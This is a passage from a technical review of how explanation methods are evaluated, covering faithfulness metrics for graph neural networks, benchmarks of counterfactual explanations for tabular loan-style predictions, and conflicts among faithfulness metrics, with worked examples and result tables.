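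Azzolin and colleagues instead propose deleting a fixed number of edges from each explanation, based on the average graph size in the dataset. A long explanation full of irrelevant edges then loses few relevant ones, so its score drops. In an experiment with GSAT, a network that selects its own explanations, they compared explanations containing the top 30% of edges with those containing the top 90%. An existing metric rose from 18 to 21 for the longer explanations, while their version fell from 54 to 34.

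They also show that the type of change made to a graph can alter a ranking. On artificial graphs, GSAT scored 78 and a similar network, LECI, scored 81 when the test could both delete edges and swap in parts of other graphs. When the test only deleted edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. A follow-up, *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, finds that networks of this kind can be accurate while giving explanations unrelated to their decisions, and that most faithfulness metrics can miss this. These networks produce their own explanations, so the findings may not apply to post hoc methods.

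### Eight methods on ten tasks

In July 2026, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, published a broader comparison that needs no planted answers or human marks. They used five datasets, including Cora, and set a task on the nodes and another on the edges of each. Some tasks were to predict a class and others a quantity, such as a film's average rating. In total they generated about two million explanations and scored edges and features separately, using four metrics:

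- **Stability** compares repeated explanations of the same input, so it measures only whether a method gives the same answer every time.
- **Effective compactness** is the number of changes, made in the explanation's order of importance, needed to alter the prediction. Counting stops at 100, and lower is better.
- **Pertinence** compares that order with random orders.
- **Time** is how long an explanation takes to compute.

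For edges, a change is a deletion. For features, it substitutes values from a typical node or edge with a different prediction. If $C_{del}(k)$ is the model's output after k changes in the explanation's order, and $C_{rand}(k)$ is the output after k changes in a random order, pertinence is the average over many random orders of

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\{C_{del}(k) < C_{rand}(k)\}$$

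where K is the effective compactness. The results for classifying nodes were as follows.

| Method | Pertinence: features | Pertinence: edges | Compactness: features | Compactness: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient x Input | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 43.1 |
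| Plain gradient | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. GraphMask learns which edges it can remove without changing the network's prediction.

Nerini and colleagues recommend Gradient x Input as the default, since it takes less than 0.03 seconds and Integrated Gradients is little better but takes about 100 times as long. They advise against GraphMask. Six of the eight methods are deterministic and score a perfect 1.00 on stability, so that metric only shows that GNNExplainer and GraphMask should be run several times.

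Gradient x Input therefore ranks first in this framework but scores the same as an empty explanation on RDT-Fidelity in BAGEL. Pertinence uses only the order of the numbers it assigns, while RDT-Fidelity uses their size to decide how much noise to mix in. The good result here makes it more likely that the low score in BAGEL came from the size of the numbers rather than a poor ranking.

The removal operation may also explain why Gradient x Input beats the plain gradient by so much on features. Most of Cora's 1,433 words are absent from any given paper. The plain gradient can rank an absent word highly because adding it would affect the prediction, but if the word is also absent from the substitute paper, the test replaces a zero with a zero. Gradient x Input gives absent words no importance, so it avoids selecting them for these replacements.

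Pertinence counts ties as failures, a flaw that Nerini and colleagues describe themselves. Suppose that over ten steps an explanation's order lowers the output more than a random order four times, ties four times and does worse twice. Its pertinence is 0.4, but counting each tie as half a win would give 0.6. Their guidelines nevertheless advise rejecting explanations that score below 0.5.

The choice of methods limits the recommendation more. Every method had to handle both nodes and edges, handle both classes and quantities, score both features and edges, and have an open-source licence. These conditions excluded SubgraphX, which had the best overlap with ShapeGGen's planted houses, as well as PGExplainer, GraphLIME and GNN-LRP, a version of relevance propagation for graphs. Zorro and PGM-Explainer are also not among the eight. The finding that a simple gradient method matches or beats more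 complex ones therefore rests on a comparison with only two methods that learn masks for graphs. The code for BAGEL and GraphXAI is public, but this library is proprietary, so other researchers can't rerun the evaluation with the missing methods.

Nerini and colleagues contrast their approach with BAGEL, which they say requires a known correct answer. BAGEL's tests based on added edges and film reviews do require one, but RDT-Fidelity and mask entropy do not. Neither benchmark covers counterfactual explanations of graphs, which identify a small change to the edges or features that reverses the prediction. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) was the first benchmark to include them, testing four counterfactual methods alongside seven that identify important parts of the graph. It found that one of the main weaknesses of the methods it tested was difficulty generating changes that are feasible in practice.

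## Counterfactual explanations of tabular predictions: CARLA, CEL and other benchmarks

Counterfactual methods are more common for tables than for graphs. A change to a loan applicant's income or debt is easy to describe, but usually many changes would get her the loan, and the benchmarks use different criteria for which one is the best explanation.

### The search as a compromise

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, framed the search as a compromise between reaching the desired output and staying close to the original input. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, writes it as

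$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\big[\lambda\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}), y^*) + d(x, \tilde{x})\big]$$

Here ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y*, d is the distance from the original input x, and λ sets the weight of ℓ relative to d. CARLA's version of the problem instead makes approval a strict condition. According to Kinjo, many methods keep a fixed λ because the strict version is often hard to solve and may have no solution, and because λ lets a user state how much failure is tolerable.

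The choice of ℓ and λ determines whether the search succeeds. The refused applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 20 (both in thousands) and two years in her job, and her score must rise from −0.1 to above 0.25. Suppose the search may change only her debt, ℓ is the squared shortfall from 0.25, and d is the change in debt divided by its range of 60. The optimal score is then about 0.21/λ short of 0.25. The search returns a debt reduction of 3.5 thousand with λ = 1 and 8.2 thousand with λ = 10. Both are too small, because she needs to pay off more than 8.75 thousand to get the loan, and no finite λ gives a large enough reduction.

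PPCEF, a method from *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024), avoids this with a loss that falls linearly and reaches zero just past the threshold. In the loan example, any λ above 0.42 would then take the search to that point. Wielopolski and colleagues rejected cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, because it keeps falling as confidence rises after the decision has changed, and so produces larger changes to the input than necessary.

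### Six measures and three ways to get the loan

Most benchmarks choose from the same six properties:

- **Validity:** the model gives the desired output for the counterfactual.
- **Proximity:** the counterfactual is close to the original input.
- **Sparsity:** it changes few features.
- **Distributional plausibility:** it resembles cases in the data.
- **Actionability:** it obeys rules about what a person can change, such as a fixed age.
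- **Robustness:** it still works after a small change in the model, in the original input or in the counterfactual itself.

For proximity, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, a package for the programming language R, use the Gower distance:

$$d(x, \tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\delta_j$$

Each of the p features has a δ value. For a numeric feature, δ is the size of the change divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, δ is 1 if the category changes and 0 if it does not.

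The applicant has many ways to get her loan. The table compares three of them, assuming ranges of 100 for income, 60 for debt and 40 for years in the job. To measure plausibility, it treats the features as independent and normally distributed around the average applicant (45, 10 and 6), with standard deviations of 20, 10 and 5. The log density is 0 for the average applicant and lower for more unusual applicants. The advice is for the coming year, so a rule forbids adding more than one year in the job.

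| | Pay off debt | Double income | Change all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, years | 30, 11, 2 | 60, 20, 2 | 35, 13, 4 |
| Score (approved above 0.25) | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Gower distance | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.072 |
| Features changed | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Log density | −0.61 | −1.10 | −0.25 |
| Rules broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Error in the weights it survives | 0.9% | 12% | 9% |

The last row gives the percentage by which all three of the model's weights could move against her before she lost the loan. Paying off debt is the smallest change, but it leaves almost no margin. If she cut her debt to 11.5 instead of 11, her score would be 0.24 and the lender would refuse her again. Doubling her income is the most robust option and breaks no rule, but few people could do it. Changing all three features produces the most typical applicant profile but takes two years.

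Some of these properties inherently conflict. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between proximity and robustness to changes in the counterfactual, because a margin of safety requires a larger change to the original input.

### Easy to check, hard to rank

Running the model once is enough to check whether a counterfactual changes the prediction, and all three options in the table do. Choosing among them requires deciding how much each property matters, which the data can't determine.

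Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlowNet*, make that decision explicit. Their method draws counterfactuals with a probability proportional to

$$R = R_v^{\lambda_v}\, R_d^{\lambda_d}\, R_p^{\lambda_p}\, R_s^{\lambda_s}$$

where the four factors reward validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity, and the user sets each exponent between 0 and 1. The sparsity factor is 1 for one changed feature and shrinks by a factor of e for each further one. Suppose the loan applicant's lender ignores distance, gives plausibility full weight and measures it by the density in the table. Paying off debt then beats changing all three features if the sparsity weight is above 0.18, and loses if it is below. Both settings are reasonable.

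Dandl and colleagues avoid setting weights in advance, and prefer methods that return several counterfactuals so that users can apply their own preferences. These methods leave out any counterfactual that another one matches or beats on every measure, so they would keep all three loan options.

The right measures also depend on what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues discuss three uses: understanding a decision, contesting it and changing a future one. The counterfactual "you would have been approved if you were a man" is useless as advice, and a benchmark that forbids changing sex would penalise it, but it may be the most valuable explanation for someone contesting the decision.

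### What the benchmarks compared

De Oliveira and Martens published one of the first large comparisons in 2021, the same year as CARLA. Later work added tree models, robustness and more datasets. *RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) provides a library for testing robustness, and *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) compares methods for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

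| Benchmark | Year | Methods | Datasets | Models explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Oliveira and Martens | 2021 | 10 | 22 | Neural network with one hidden layer |
| CARLA | 2021 | 11 | 3 | Logistic regression; small neural network |
| R package | 2023 | 3 | 6 | Random forest; XGBoost; support vector machine; logistic regression; neural network |
| RobustX, published example | 2025 | 6 | 1 | Small neural network |
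| *Counterfactual Maps* | 2026 | 5 | 5 | Random forest |
| CEL | 2026 | 14 | 18 | Logistic or linear regression; neural network |

CEL has the most controlled design. Furman and colleagues split each dataset's rows into five parts and run the experiment five times, testing on a different part each time. Thirteen datasets are used to predict a class and five to predict a quantity, with two types of model for each task. Ten of the methods explain one prediction at a time. The others look for a single change that works for everybody, or one for each group of similar people. The published charts average the results for the two types of model, so they don't show whether a method does well on one and badly on the other.

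No method was best on everything in CARLA, CEL or the study by de Oliveira and Martens. Among the methods in CEL that explain single predictions of a class, CADEX finds the closest counterfactuals and DiCE changes the fewest features. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which use a model of the data distribution, combine near-perfect validity with high plausibility. CCHVAE takes 12 seconds on average, while CEGP, which steers the search towards typical cases, takes 474.

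Furman and colleagues object that CARLA does not fix the models, preprocessing and rules across experiments. CARLA and CEL also use different versions of the Give Me Some Credit dataset. CARLA's has 150,000 rows, and 93% of the people in it had no serious payment trouble. CEL's has 16,714 rows, split evenly between the two classes.

### Failed searches can improve an average

A method that fails on the hard cases can still have a low average distance, because the average includes only the cases where it found a counterfactual. Suppose one method finds counterfactuals for four applicants, at distances of 1, 1, 3 and 3, and another finds them only for the first two, at 0.8 each. The first method's average distance is 2 and the second's is 0.8, although the second found no counterfactual for half of the applicants.

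CARLA's results for a neural network on the Adult Income table raise this problem. AR-LIME uses LIME to fit a linear formula to the network, then searches for the smallest change to a person's features that gives the desired outcome under that formula. Redundancy counts the changed features that could each be reset on their own without losing the desired outcome. Violations are changes to age, sex or race.

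| Method | Success rate | Redundancy | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| DiCE | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 3.77 | 0.09 |
| Wachter | 0.50 | 4.45 | 0.83 |
| CLUE | 1.00 | 8.05 | 1.28 |
| REVISE | 1.00 | 8.65 | 1.33 |

AR-LIME makes no unnecessary changes, but it succeeds for only 28% of people, and for only 7% on Give Me Some Credit. These may be the easy cases, close to the decision threshold. A fair comparison with DiCE would use only the people for whom both methods succeed.

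Low redundancy is not always an advantage either. In the loan example, the option that changes all three features has a redundancy of 2, because resetting either income or years alone still gives an approval, with a score of 0.28. Resetting both lowers the score to 0.18 and gives a refusal, so only one of the two changes is unnecessary. Without the extra two years, the counterfactual would also remain valid only for errors of up to about 2% in the weights, instead of 9%.

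De Oliveira and Martens gave every failure the worst possible rank. CADEX succeeded far more often, so it ranked first on Euclidean distance among realistic counterfactuals, even though its average distance was 4.54 and the runner-up's was 1.5. Readers need both ranks and plain averages, because ranks of this kind mostly measure how often a method succeeds and averages leave out failures.

CEL reports success separately, but the same caution applies to its other scores. AReS, which looks for one change that works for everybody, succeeds for only 17% of people in the Adult Income dataset. T-CREx, which works on groups, produces closer and more plausible counterfactuals than the competing method GLANCE, but has a very low success rate.

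For models that predict a quantity, CEL replaces the success rate with the average distance between the requested output and the one achieved. The requested increase is 20% of the outcome's range, or 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both methods tested miss by about 0.1, half the requested increase. Returning the original input unchanged would miss by 0.2. Furman and colleagues recommend Wachter's method for this task because it is faster and its counterfactuals are more plausible, but they compared it with only one other method.

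### Categories and distances

A model usually receives a category such as housing as several yes-or-no columns, one each for "owner", "renter" and "other". A search that treats these columns as ordinary numbers may propose an applicant with 0.6 for "owner" and 0.7 for "renter". The model will still return an output, so the counterfactual can be valid even though no such applicant could exist.

De Oliveira and Martens measured how often counterfactuals are realistic. They called a counterfactual realistic if each categorical feature had exactly one active column, each number stayed within its observed range, and known equations between columns still held, such as the one relating a cell's area to its radius. CADEX found valid counterfactuals for 90% of 3,925 cases, but valid and realistic ones for only 66%, and no other method exceeded 33%. Growing Spheres produced by far the closest counterfactuals,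 but 77% of its valid ones were unrealistic. On tables that mix numbers and categories, CADEX succeeded in 597 of 1,000 cases and the next best method in 114.

These figures partly reflect the software, because De Oliveira and Martens ran every method with its default settings and some methods have no option for keeping categories intact. CARLA avoids the problem by reducing every categorical feature to two values, such as "husband" and "not husband", because several of its methods cannot handle more. This makes the comparison possible, but it doesn't test how methods handle the features with more than two categories found in real tables.

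In half of its experiments, *CounterFlowNet* divides each numerical feature into four ranges holding equal numbers of people and trains the model on those ranges. The smallest possible change to income is then a move to the next range, so exact distances are meaningless. In the other half, the model receives the original numbers.

Even without categories, the ranking depends on which distance is used. CARLA adds up the scaled changes, while CEL takes the square root of the sum of their squares (the Euclidean distance). The results for the three loan options are as follows.

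| | Pay off debt | Double income | Change all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scaled changes | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.217 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.136 |

Paying off debt is the closest option by CARLA's measure, but changing all three features is the closest by CEL's, because squaring makes several small changes count for less than one large one. The benchmarks' results show similar reversals. CLUE and REVISE have the lowest sums in CARLA among the methods that model how features vary together, but they also change the most features. On mixed tables, de Oliveira and Martens found that Growing Spheres did best on Euclidean distance, but SEDC did best when they divided each change by how much the feature typically varies.

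The Gower distance also assumes that a change of category is as large as moving a number across its whole range, and counts each as 1. In the loan table, going from renter to "other" would count as much as earning 100 thousand more.

### Does the density model favour PPCEF?

The measures of plausibility differ even more. CARLA calculates the share of a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours in the data for which the model predicts the favourable class. Pawelczyk and colleagues take a high share as a sign that the counterfactual is not an outlier. But a counterfactual far from every real person in the data also has five nearest neighbours, and the model may predict the favourable class for all of them. Shares close to 1 are easy to reach on CARLA's version of Give Me Some Credit, where 93% of people belong to the favourable class.

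CEL instead estimates how common each counterfactual is among people for whom the model gives the desired output. It uses a normalizing flow, a network that turns a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, into the distribution of the data through a series of reversible steps. The log density of a case x with outcome y is

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(z) - \sum_{k}\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right|$$

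where z is the point in the simple distribution that the steps turn into x. The sum measures how much the steps $f_k$ stretch the space around that point. Stretching spreads the same probability over a larger region, so it lowers the density.

PPCEF also uses a flow, and searches for counterfactuals that the flow gives a high density. Oleksii Furman and Maciej Zięba co-wrote both PPCEF and CEL, and CEL cites the PPCEF paper to justify choosing this type of flow. CEL mentions fitting one density model per data split and passing a flow to PPCEF, so PPCEF may have searched with the same fitted flow that later scored it. In that case, PPCEF could benefit from the flow's mistakes. For example, if the flow wrongly gave a high density to 20-year-olds with thirty years in a job, PPCEF could propose them and still score well.

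Two facts limit this advantage. PPCEF stops optimizing for higher density once a counterfactual reaches the median density of the training data, so it does not maximize the score. CCHVAE also scores well under the flow, even though it models the data with a different kind of network.

Other measures may rank the methods differently. The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, and lower values in *CounterFlowNet* mean a more plausible point. On all five tables where *CounterFlowNet* compares the two, DiCE has a better value than CCHVAE, for example 0.17 against 0.22 on Adult Income and 0.05 against 0.57 on Give Me Some Credit. In CEL, CCHVAE has a higher density than DiCE. These results aren't directly comparable, because *CounterFlowNet* used a version of DiCE that searches among existing cases, whereas CEL describes DiCE as an optimisation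 method. CEL also concludes that SACE, which builds counterfactuals from real cases, adheres most strongly to the data, although CEL's density results favour PPCEF and CCHVAE. Scoring every method with several density models that weren't used in the search would show how large PPCEF's advantage is.

A higher density is not always better, either. In the loan example, the median log density of real applicants is −1.18, and all three counterfactuals are above it, so they are all more typical than the median applicant. Under PPCEF's rule, they would be equally plausible, but ranking them by log density puts the option that changes all three features clearly ahead.

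The R package study raises a similar question about MOC, which Dandl helped to develop. MOC searches directly for counterfactuals that do well on the study's measures of validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. The study's overall score is the hypervolume, the share of possible score combinations that at least one of a method's counterfactuals matches or beats. MOC also keeps searching until its hypervolume stops improving, and it came first on that score, closely followed by NICE. But NICE, which starts from a similar real case and copies its values one at a time, produced more plausible counterfactuals than MOC. WhatIf returns similar real people who got the desired outcome, so its suggestions are always plausible, but they change many features.

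### When the lender retrains the model

A counterfactual given as advice has to work months later, when the lender may have a new model. Jiang and colleagues point out that a bank could be liable for inconsistent statements if an applicant follows its advice and is refused again. RobustX contains nine methods designed for robustness and four that are not. The published example compares six of the thirteen on 102 cases from a table of radar signals. In this example, a counterfactual counts as robust if it stays valid for every model whose weights differ from the original model's by no more than 0.005.

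| Method | Designed for robustness | Distance | Robust | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | No | 2.95 | 0% | 3.4 |
| KDTreeNNCE | No | 5.76 | 51.6% | 0.2 |
| MCER | Yes | 4.84 | 64.8% | 137.6 |
| PROPLACE | Yes | 6.02 | 100% | 12.9 |
| RNCE | Yes | 6.03 | 100% | 3.9 |
| STCE | Yes | 7.30 | 100% | 39.7 |

All six methods have perfect validity, so a benchmark that measured only validity and distance would put MCE first. MCE looks for the closest possible counterfactual, which lies at the edge of the approved region. Some tiny change in the weights can always push it out, so MCE's 0% follows almost directly from the definition. The test looks for the worst change within the limit, so some of MCE's counterfactuals might still survive an ordinary retraining. KDTreeNNCE returns real cases, many of which lie well inside the region.

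Jiang and colleagues suggest that a user might pick RNCE, which is fully robust and almost as fast as MCE, although its counterfactuals are about twice as far from the original inputs. The example uses only one dataset and one small network, so it is more a demonstration of the software than a ranking of the methods. CEL does not measure robustness, which its paper lists as future work.

### Tree models

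Lenders often use tree models such as XGBoost, but CARLA and CEL test only regressions and neural networks. Methods that search by following the gradient cannot run on tree models. Retraining is also a bigger problem for tree models. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) warns that they can change a lot after retraining on very similar data.

The R package study includes a random forest and XGBoost, and its three methods need only the model's outputs. It explains ten cases per dataset, for a total of 300 across all the models. Speed depended on the size of the table. With 100 features, NICE took 17 times as long as MOC on average, because NICE may have to test 5,050 changed inputs for each of its three search settings.

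Two methods in *Counterfactual Maps* are guaranteed to find the closest valid counterfactual for a random forest. Validity and distance therefore can't distinguish between them, and no other method can find a smaller valid change. However, MCE's results in RobustX show that the smallest change is fragile.

### Advice that people can act on

The benchmarks change one column without adjusting the others that would change with it. An income of 48 would get the refused applicant her loan if her other features stayed the same. But if she got the higher income by changing employers, her years in the job would fall from two to zero, her score would be 0.16 and the lender would refuse her again. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such links underestimates the effort required. They left out causal methods because these usually require knowing the true causal relations between features,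 which is rarely possible, and said they planned to add them later. Dandl and colleagues leave out causal links for the same reason.

Rules about which features may change only roughly approximate what people can do. De Oliveira and Martens did not score actionability. They argue that a table records people at one moment, so it cannot show how their circumstances could change, and that writing rules by hand is slow and error-prone. They also consider actionability less fundamental than realism, because nobody can aim to become an applicant who could not exist.

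Only a study with people can show whether they could act on the advice in a counterfactual explanation. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) describes user studies as the gold standard, but none of the papers it covered included one. They used distance and the number of changes as proxies. CARLA and CEL rely on the same kinds of measures, so neither tests whether a refused applicant would find it easier to pay off 9 thousand of debt or to earn 18 thousand more.

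Advice that works for one person may also stop working when many people follow it. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) simulated this by repeatedly moving a random group of people to their counterfactuals and retraining the model. In an illustration with two features, the decision boundary moved towards the refused group each time. A bank using such a model would lend to more people, but its borrowers would be less creditworthy on average and more of them would default. If the bank then stopped giving advice, later applicants would lose out. Altmeyer and colleagues found shifts large enough to make such advice impractical in some situations. They propose adding a term for harm to others to the search objective, and some of their remedies reduced the problem. A benchmark cannot detect the problem if it explains each case separately with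 a fixed model.

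## Whether faithfulness metrics measure the same thing

Counterfactual benchmarks report distance and plausibility as separate properties, so they aren't expected to rank explanations the same way. Most metrics for attributions and rationales are called faithfulness metrics, but their rankings conflict too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines two metrics as rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

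### Two rationales for a three-word review

Suppose a model reads the review "superb, never dull" and assigns these probabilities that it is positive:

| Words the model receives | Probability |
|---|---|
| superb, never, dull | 0.9 |
| superb | 0.9 |
| never | 0.5 |
| never, dull | 0.8 |
| superb, dull | 0.6 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One explanation names "superb" as the rationale and the other names "never". Sufficiency is the fall in probability when only the rationale remains, so lower is better. It is 0 for "superb" and 0.4 for "never", which ranks "superb" first. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the rationale is deleted, so higher is better. It is 0.1 for "superb" and 0.3 for "never", which ranks "never" first.

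Each preference is based on a fact about the model. "Superb" alone is enough to produce the prediction, but removing it barely changes the prediction, because "never dull" is almost as positive. Removing "never" turns "dull" into a complaint.

One might blame the conflict on "dull", which counts for or against the review depending on its neighbour. But Shanklin and colleagues prove that conflicts also occur in a simpler model, with four yes-or-no features, where adding a feature never lowers the score. Their proof also covers infidelity, the squared error when an attribution is used to predict changes in the output. Here are their three attributions, rescaled so that the full input scores 1:

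| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The first attribution gives each feature a value equal to the fall in score when only that feature is removed, so its infidelity is zero. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two highest-ranked features.

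A single such case makes two metrics rank-non-equivalent, even if they agree on almost every explanation that people encounter in practice. Experiments are needed to find out how often they conflict.

### Comparisons, responses and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues write many metrics in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\mathrm{Faith}_\Sigma(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\big[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\big]$$

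Here e is the explanation of the model's output for input x, and s is the model's score for that output. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs ω to compare with x. The rule ℓ sets what counts as a favourable response, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results, usually by averaging. For the comprehensiveness of "superb", x is compared only with "never dull", a fall in the score counts as favourable, and the result is 0.1.

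They express eight metrics in this form, including these six:

| Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | The output changes by the amount that the attribution predicts | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features set to a baseline value | Larger changes for groups with larger total attribution | Correlation |
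| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | The score falls | One comparison |
| PGI | Noise in the top features | The score changes in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale deleted | The score stays high | One comparison |
| PGU | Noise in the other features | The score stays the same | Mean |

Comprehensiveness and PGI both alter the features that an explanation ranks highest, but comprehensiveness increases only when the model's score falls, while PGI increases when the score moves in either direction. For example, deleting the one complaint in a mostly positive review raises the score, so an explanation that ranks the complaint highly does worse on comprehensiveness but better on PGI.

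The functional covers only tests that use the outputs of a fixed model, so it leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model. It also doesn't rank the metrics, so anyone choosing one still has to justify its comparisons, responses and aggregation for their particular use.

### The reasons on a refusal notice

That choice has consequences under US law, which requires a creditor who refuses a loan to tell the applicant the "principal reasons". In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons. Their procedure groups related columns into factors, such as credit history, and takes an approved applicant as a reference. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the refused and approved applicants' scores among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, this is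 equivalent to ranking them by a form of faithfulness correlation.

Under the official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons must be factors that the creditor actually scored, and the creditor may not omit a principal reason. Observational Shapley values are therefore a poor choice, because they can attribute a decision to a postcode column that the model ignores. The creditor also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice is a rationale, and the sizes of the attributions matter only for selecting the factors.

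The reference is less settled. The official interpretation allows, for example, comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those at or just above the passing score, and these can produce different notices. The refused applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 20 and two years in her job. Compared with the average applicant (45, 10 and 6), her debt lowers her score by 0.4 and her income by 0.3, so a notice with one reason would name debt. If applicants at or just above the passing score instead averaged 45, 18 and 2, her income would lower her score by 0.3 and her debt by only 0.08, so the notice would name income.

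Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the threshold because the notice has to explain why the creditor refused the application and should show the applicant where she fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues' argument is good, but it concerns the purpose of the notice, and the official examples also allow the other average.

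There is no settled way to divide credit among features that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to short history and high credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the log-odds by 4. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

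Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also miss the factors responsible for a penalty. If the penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. The law requires the principal reasons but has no rule for dividing a joint effect.

### One quantity, measured badly

Researchers interpret the conflicts between metrics in three ways. Some believe that an explanation has one true degree of faithfulness and that the metrics measure it with error. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, looked for such errors using decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about single features. They trained the trees to predict a number calculated from the counts of circles, squares and crosses in synthetic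 images. They explained each prediction by listing the pixels that the tree had checked, weighted by impurity, a measure of how well each question separated the training images.

They regarded these explanations as perfectly faithful and so expected a perfect score from every metric. One set of images had a black background and the other had photographed textures:

| Metric | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
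|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

The faithfulness estimate metric removes one part of the input at a time, much like XAI-Bench's faithfulness score. Region perturbation measures the average drop in the model's output as parts are removed in order of importance.

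Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the metrics aren't reliable enough for real use, and they blame unfamiliar inputs. Blacking out part of an image creates an odd patch on a textured background but changes little on a black one. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gives the same reason for the metrics' unreliability. The large drops in the two correlation scores support their view. But region perturbation did not get worse, although they say all four metrics did. Its perfect score is also not 1, because the average fall depends on how high the output was at the start.

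The expected scores are also based on the assumption that a record of the tree's path should match the effects of altering pixels. Suppose a tree first checks income and approves anyone with at least 40, then checks the debt of everyone else and approves those with less than 5. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 is refused after both checks. Replacing her income with the average of 45 reverses the decision, but replacing her debt with the average of 10 changes nothing. A removal test is therefore correct to give debt no credit, even though debt is on the path. Some of the low scores may reflect this difference rather than an error in the metrics. Impurity is a further mismatch because it describes the training images as a whole and isn't measured in units of the output.

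### Several quantities under one name

Others think the metrics measure different things. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) reached this view in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* by treating explanation methods as psychological tests and checking whether the scores were consistent. They used 10,000 small photographs, one image classifier, four attribution methods and an edge detector as a baseline.

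One metric removed the most important pixels first and recorded the average fall in the classifier's confidence, so higher scores were better. Another removed the least important pixels first, so lower scores were better. The rankings reversed between the two metrics. SHAP and Gradient x Input did best on the first, while the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best on the second, where Gradient x Input came last. This resembles the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the three-word review.

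Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes. One is that replacing pixels in a plain area with the average colour removes little information, which favours methods that highlight edges. The other is that SHAP and Gradient x Input give some pixels negative scores, and the test removed the most negative pixels first. These two methods did worse than a random order overall, but better than random on the 1,600 photographs where the classifier's confidence was at most 0.8.

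For SHAP, the two pixel-removal scores had a correlation of 0.77 across photographs. A high score is good on one metric and bad on the other, so unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed one of the scales, the metrics tended to disagree about which photographs SHAP explained well. One possible reason is that some photographs are easy to disrupt whichever pixels are removed. The type of faithfulness score that XAI-Bench uses had correlations of only 0 to 0.34 with the metric that removes important pixels first.

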